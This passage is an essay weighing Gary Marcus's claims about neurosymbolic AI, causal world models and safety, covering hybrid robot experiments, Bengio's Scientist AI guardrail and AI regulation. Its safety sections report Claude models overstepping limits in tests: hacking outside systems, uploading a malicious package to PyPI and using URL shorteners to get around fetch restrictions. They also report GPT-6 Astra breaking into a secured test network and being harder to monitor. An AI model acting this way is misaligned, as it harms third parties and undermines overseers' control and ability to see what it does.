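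In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), Marcus made the bolder claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is better because it is neurosymbolic and not because of scaling. He was writing after the source code leaked for its harness, the ordinary software that runs the language model's tools, memory and control loop. He described a central file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, much of it one big set of if-then rules. But almost any large program contains if-then rules, and he doesn't compare Claude Code's performance with and without them. Nor does he identify any causal knowledge in the file. The leak shows that Claude Code is a hybrid by his definition, but not that this explains its success. Browning and LeCun had already dismissed as "semantics" the similar question of whether the code needed to run a network makes it a hybrid.

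GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, was a better example for Marcus. It scored 63% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, and 99% with an adapter harness. In posts that Marcus reproduces, ARC Prize describes the notes Astra wrote while playing. In one game it recorded the current level, which way a hub was pointing, the lengths of the moving parts, and which control carried out each operation. This record resembles what Marcus means by a world model, and it is also a causal model because it connects actions to their results. Marcus called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating".

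Andrew Lampinen, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher, thinks such successes vindicate the other side. In *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* (2026), he traces the idea of symbols as external tools to the connectionists, who championed neural networks in the 1980s. They argued that because people are good at patterns and poor at logic, people write equations down and solve them in easy steps, some of which they can do in their heads with practice. Lampinen says that language models now do mathematics in much this way, and that the symbols they use are tools and "not the intelligence itself". Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues had already predicted in *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that fluent use of symbols would emerge in agents that learn.

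Lampinen's main evidence comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024 a DeepMind system that worked in Lean, a formal language for proofs, reached the silver-medal standard after people translated the problems for it. A year later a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold. The comparison is suggestive, but the underlying language models had also improved, so one can't credit the whole gain to dropping Lean. Griffiths and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, that modern networks have abilities that researchers once took as evidence for symbols in the human mind.

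Marcus and Lampinen largely agree on what these systems do. The results support Marcus on the usefulness of symbols and suggest that Hinton was wrong to oppose any combination of networks with programs. They give much less support to the claim that designers must build the symbols in. Engineers supplied o3's code interpreter, but the network learned what to write in it, and Astra composed its own symbolic models of games it had never seen. In 2022 Marcus counted deep learning systems among those that cannot reliably acquire symbol manipulation. Astra appears to have acquired it, although he is right that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is.

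The evidence on innate causal priors is less clear. Astra presumably comes to a new game with expectations about objects and causes, but it could have learned these in training, and OpenAI has disclosed too little about the system to tell whether it did. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), Belle and Marcus argue against the view that "scaling is all you need" and say that large networks still struggle to reason reliably with symbols. One can accept that and still think networks will learn their symbols and priors.

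### A comparison on a robot task

The best argument for building in symbols is that it can save a great deal of data and energy. In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) compared a hybrid with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. A simulated robot arm had to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of pieces from one place to another without putting a larger piece on a smaller one.

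The researchers trained the network on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games. They trained the hybrid on only 50 demonstrations of stacking, with no complete games. From these it learned symbolic rules for a planner, along with small neural networks to carry out each movement. The researchers also tested a version of the vision-language-action model that received a correct plan one step at a time. These were the success rates:

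| Task | Network alone | Network given a correct plan | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one block | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Three-block puzzle | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four-block puzzle, not in training | 0% | 0% | 78% |

Training the hybrid took 34 minutes, while training the network took about 40 hours and 80 times as much energy. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus welcomed the results but acknowledged that the hybrid was built for this purpose and that the approach is no panacea. He also wrote that the networks worked fine on small versions of the puzzle, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 34%.

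The middle column makes the results hard to interpret. If the network had failed only because it could not plan, a correct plan should have helped, but the network did worse with one. Duggan and colleagues found that most failures were physical, with the arm repeatedly missing its target. The hybrid had a separate detector for locating blocks and separate controllers for each part of a movement, so its advantage did not come from symbols alone. The experiment shows that a well-designed hybrid can beat a general network on a puzzle with strict rules, but it provides little evidence about whether the network understood those rules.

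The benefits have been smaller in tests on real robots. *NS-VLA* (2026) reports that adding symbolic structure raised success from 40% to 60% in 100 trials of each system. In *SkipVLA* (2026), classical planning cut the energy used per successful trial by 52% with one newer vision-language-action model and by 29% with another.

The hybrid's learned rules are also relevant to the gap in Marcus's 2020 proposal. In *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025), which presents the method, one learned rule covers every move in the Towers of Hanoi. A piece can go onto another if both have nothing on top and the one underneath is larger. After the move, whatever the piece was resting on is free. This is a small causal model, because it gives the effects of an action and applies to any pieces that meet the conditions. The system learned it from demonstrations,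 but people had labelled the actions and the designers had chosen the form of the rules. Learning the container axioms would be a much bigger step, because they cover objects and liquids of every kind and nobody would have labelled the relevant actions in advance.

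## Whether missing causal understanding makes AI unsafe

The fourth premise, that systems without causal world models are unsafe, has the most practical consequences. In *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis argue that a machine needs concepts such as time, space and causality before it can follow a general instruction like "a robot may not injure a human being".

1. Nobody can list every harmful act in advance, so people have to give machines general rules.
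2. To follow a rule against injuring people, a machine must recognise injuries, including kinds that its training never covered.
3. It must also foresee when its actions, or its failure to act, would injure someone.
4. Foreseeing the effects of actions requires a causal model.
5. A machine without one can match the words of the rule to familiar cases but cannot reliably apply it to new ones.

Marcus and Davis gave InfoQ the example of a robot waiter, which should know not to hand a guest a broken wine glass even if no one has told it so. A programmer could add a rule about broken glasses, but would then need others for chipped plates and scalding soup. A robot that knew what sharp edges and hot liquids do to people would not need a separate rule for each case.

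An invented boiler shows why the fourth step matters. Its pressure is dangerously high on 10 days in every 100. On those days a pipe bursts 50% of the time if the relief valve stays shut and 20% of the time if someone opens it. On other days no pipe ever bursts. The operators open the valve on nine of the ten dangerous days and leave it shut on the other 91 days, only one of which is dangerous. A machine that learned from their log would find:

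P(burst | valve open) = 0.2

P(burst | valve shut) = 0.5 / 91 ≈ 0.005

Open valves go with bursts because operators open them when a burst is likely. A machine with instructions to prevent harm, and nothing but these figures, would keep the valve shut. But the effects of setting the valve every day, whatever the pressure, are:

P(burst | do(valve open)) = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

P(burst | do(valve shut)) = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

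Keeping the valve shut would more than double the number of bursts. The machine would cause harm by following a sensible rule.

In June 2025 Marcus applied the argument to chatbots. Claude had written instructions not to help anyone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but people could still talk it into doing so. Marcus argued that this happened because Claude could not relate the words of the rule to a model of human biology or of the conversation it was in. Another possible explanation is that a chatbot can accurately represent what a poison does and still give way because its training rewarded helpfulness too strongly. Marcus also cited a journalist who asked xAI's Grok for a persuasive essay on the health benefits of being hit by a bus, which Grok wrote. This example is weaker, because a comedy writer who understands the danger could write the same essay.

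Even if all five steps hold, they don't show that a system with a good causal model is safe. Marcus wrote in 2020 that trustworthiness also requires good values and good engineering. A system without a causal model isn't necessarily dangerous, either. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) points out that no search engine or route planner has ever unexpectedly hacked a website. Those programs also have no concept of harm, but they are fairly safe because they can do so little and because their designers thought about the consequences. The premise is therefore most plausible for systems with broad powers and open-ended tasks, such as current AI agents.

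### Misunderstanding and competence

An AI system can cause harm because it misunderstands the effects of its actions, as with the boiler. It can also cause harm when it predicts those effects well but has a harmful goal or a malicious user. A better causal model reduces the first danger but may increase the second.

Marcus's June 2025 essay gives an example of misunderstanding. The computer scientist Vered Shwartz showed AI systems a video of a monkey that climbs across the front of a moving bus, snatches a bag and leaves. One system described the monkey exploring the dashboard and hopping out, but didn't mention the bag. Marcus called the idea of armies using such tools in war "halfway between alarming and preposterous". A better model of who did what would help here.

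Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) offers mixed evidence on this question. During security tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems on four occasions. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the open internet. According to Security Affairs' *A New Claude’s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, one research model recognised a real company's name, concluded that the internet was real and treated the target as out of scope. Better understanding reduced the danger in that case, but the model needed a fact about its situation rather than new causal knowledge.

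In other cases, Claude had evidence that it was on the real internet but tended to disregard or misinterpret it. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It also found recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. In the incident that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. A more accurate causal model would have done little to prevent recklessness, which depends on how much weight a system gives to the consequences it can foresee. When Anthropic recreated the scenarios with newer models, the rate of severely harmful actions fell from 82% to about 31–33%, according to Security Affairs. That is a large improvement, but the rate is still far too high for anyone to trust the models with such work.

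A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, some on websites run by US government agencies. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and accessed data that required a fee or an access token. It also used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

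Claude may have misunderstood the form, failing to foresee that submitting it would affect real people. But mostly Claude worked around restrictions instead of stopping. That takes some causal knowledge, at least of what a restriction blocks and what will get past it, so a system that knew less about the web might have caused less trouble. Claude needed to respect the restrictions, perhaps by working out why somebody had put them there. Marcus and Davis can fairly say that their list always included knowledge of people and their values, but that is a separate item from causality.

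In December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a case in which the danger came entirely from the models' competence. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

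The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. In Pearl's terms, this is "doing" as well as "seeing". AISI didn't measure how good the models' causal knowledge was, but finding an unplanned route through a network depends on predicting what each step will change. Better causal knowledge would make such attacks more dangerous, and so would the reliability that Marcus, with good reason, wants.

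Marcus has a partial answer. Outside a test, safeguards are supposed to stop criminals from using these abilities, and they are easier to get around if they respond only to the wording of a request. A system that understood what its help would lead to could better judge when to refuse. But the same steps can be used to test a company's defences or to rob it, and even a human expert may be unable to tell from a request which the user intends.

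### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio proposes building AI that can understand and explain the world without pursuing goals in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) outlines such a system, called "Scientist AI". It would combine a world model that generates theories to explain the data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. The outputs of both would include estimates of uncertainty. Researchers could use the system to speed up science or as a guardrail for AI agents. The guardrail would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause various harms, and block the action if the risk was higher than people were willing to accept.

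The guardrail has to predict the effects of interventions. If it relied on the correlations in the boiler log, it would block opening the valve. Yet the Scientist AI learns by explaining observations, and these often fit several causal theories, as the barometer log did. Bengio and colleagues address this by having the system weigh many theories by their probability instead of settling on one. It can also propose experiments that people could run to tell the theories apart. This is a sensible answer, but it works only if the system considers a theory that is roughly correct. A guardrail that took seriously every theory that fit the observations might also block many harmless actions.

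A forecast can affect the outcome it predicts, as when an election prediction might influence voters and help bring about the predicted result. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the Scientist AI what would happen in a world where it didn't exist or had no effect on anything else, which is a counterfactual question in Pearl's sense.

Bengio and Marcus both want a world model that is separate from the machinery that uses it, and both distrust systems that merely imitate people. Bengio also accepts something close to the first step of the critics' argument, since he and his colleagues think it is impossible to define right and wrong formally without listing every possible case. But Marcus wants machines that understand the rules they receive, while Bengio wants to avoid giving the most capable machines any goals. He fears that agents will become more dangerous as they become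 more competent, because an agent may pursue a badly specified goal too effectively or learn a different goal from the one its developers intended, and self-preservation will help it with almost any goal.

Bengio and colleagues also disagree with Marcus about design, since their Scientist AI would use neural networks to approximate the probabilities and would not require his built-in symbols. They expect it to become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution that more computation should bring it closer to. The system remains a research plan, and it doesn't remove the danger from malicious users. Someone could ask it to rate a thousand plans for a crime, then carry out the best one. Bengio and colleagues would use a second copy of the system to screen the answers, which brings back the problem of recognising harmful requests.

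### Whether explicit models are easier to inspect

Explicit models might also make AI safer by letting people check what a system is relying on before it acts. Marcus has long complained that LLMs are black boxes. But when he praised GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 for writing symbolic models of unfamiliar games, he also noted that it appeared less monitorable than earlier systems, meaning that people would find it harder to detect what it was doing. He called that combination "not great from a safety perspective". He added that Astra seemed easier to align, though he was not sure why.

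Astra's case suggests that writing down a model is not enough. The system also has to act on the model it wrote. Researchers could check this by editing the written model and watching the system's behaviour, much as they did with the Othello network. For example, one of Astra's notes gives a moving part a length of 1. If changing that to 2 didn't alter the next move, the note would be a poor guide to what Astra was doing.

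People also have to be able to understand the model. The same note begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", which is hard to understand for anyone who hasn't played the game, and a model of a company's network would be much larger. Bengio and colleagues expect the Scientist AI's theories to be interpretable because scientific theories usually are, but they haven't yet shown this for a model that large.

Inspectors most need to see what the system is trying to do. An accurate map of a network looks the same whether whoever holds it plans to repair the network or break into it. In the cases Anthropic described in October, a record of Claude's plan to get past the restriction would have been more useful than a record of how each website worked.

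### Marcus on pauses, monitoring and regulation

Marcus has become much more alarmed since *Rebooting AI*. In 2019 he and Davis told InfoQ that they worried most that AI's benefits would go unrealised. By 9 September 2026 Marcus was calling for a public boycott of generative AI. He wanted companies to stop building, or at least deploying, "incorrigible AI", and to stop giving it access to the internet. He uses "incorrigible" for any AI that people cannot trust or align with human values, whereas safety researchers usually use it for AI that resists correction. He would lift the pause once developers could ensure reliability, and he wants a deal with China so that the restraint is not one-sided.

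Marcus doesn't expect AI to wipe out humanity, but he worries about AI-generated pathogens, wars started or escalated by disinformation, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. He insists that the machines are too unreliable, not "too smart". That view fits the incidents in Anthropic's tests fairly well, but it fits his own list of catastrophes less well, because designing a pathogen or disabling a power grid takes a capable system. AISI's results three months later made the danger from capable systems harder to dismiss.

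As a technical remedy, Marcus proposes either making LLMs more reliable or starting again with determinism as "the central mission". A deterministic program is easier to test because it always gives the same output for the same input, but it can still lack causal understanding. A program that read the boiler log and kept the valve shut would be deterministic and make the same mistake every time. In Communications of the ACM in 2025, Marcus had described a more ambitious hope of combining the causal reasoning of the best scientists with the power of modern computers. Such a machine could do enormous good, but it would also need very careful control.

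In the PBS News interview *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), on 29 September, Marcus argued that companies cannot be left to police themselves. Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026) reports that a week later he warned that AI would cost lives and called the White House's safety frameworks insufficient. He had already criticised the government for allowing the release of Astra, with its reduced monitorability, without public comment.

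Of these positions, the demand to rebuild AI on a different core depends most on the causal argument, and it is much weaker if neural networks can learn good causal models. The case for a pause needs only evidence that current systems are unreliable, whatever the reason. The case for monitoring and outside regulation doesn't depend on the causal argument. A system that understood causes well would need both at least as much, since it could do more damage if people misused it or it had the wrong aims.
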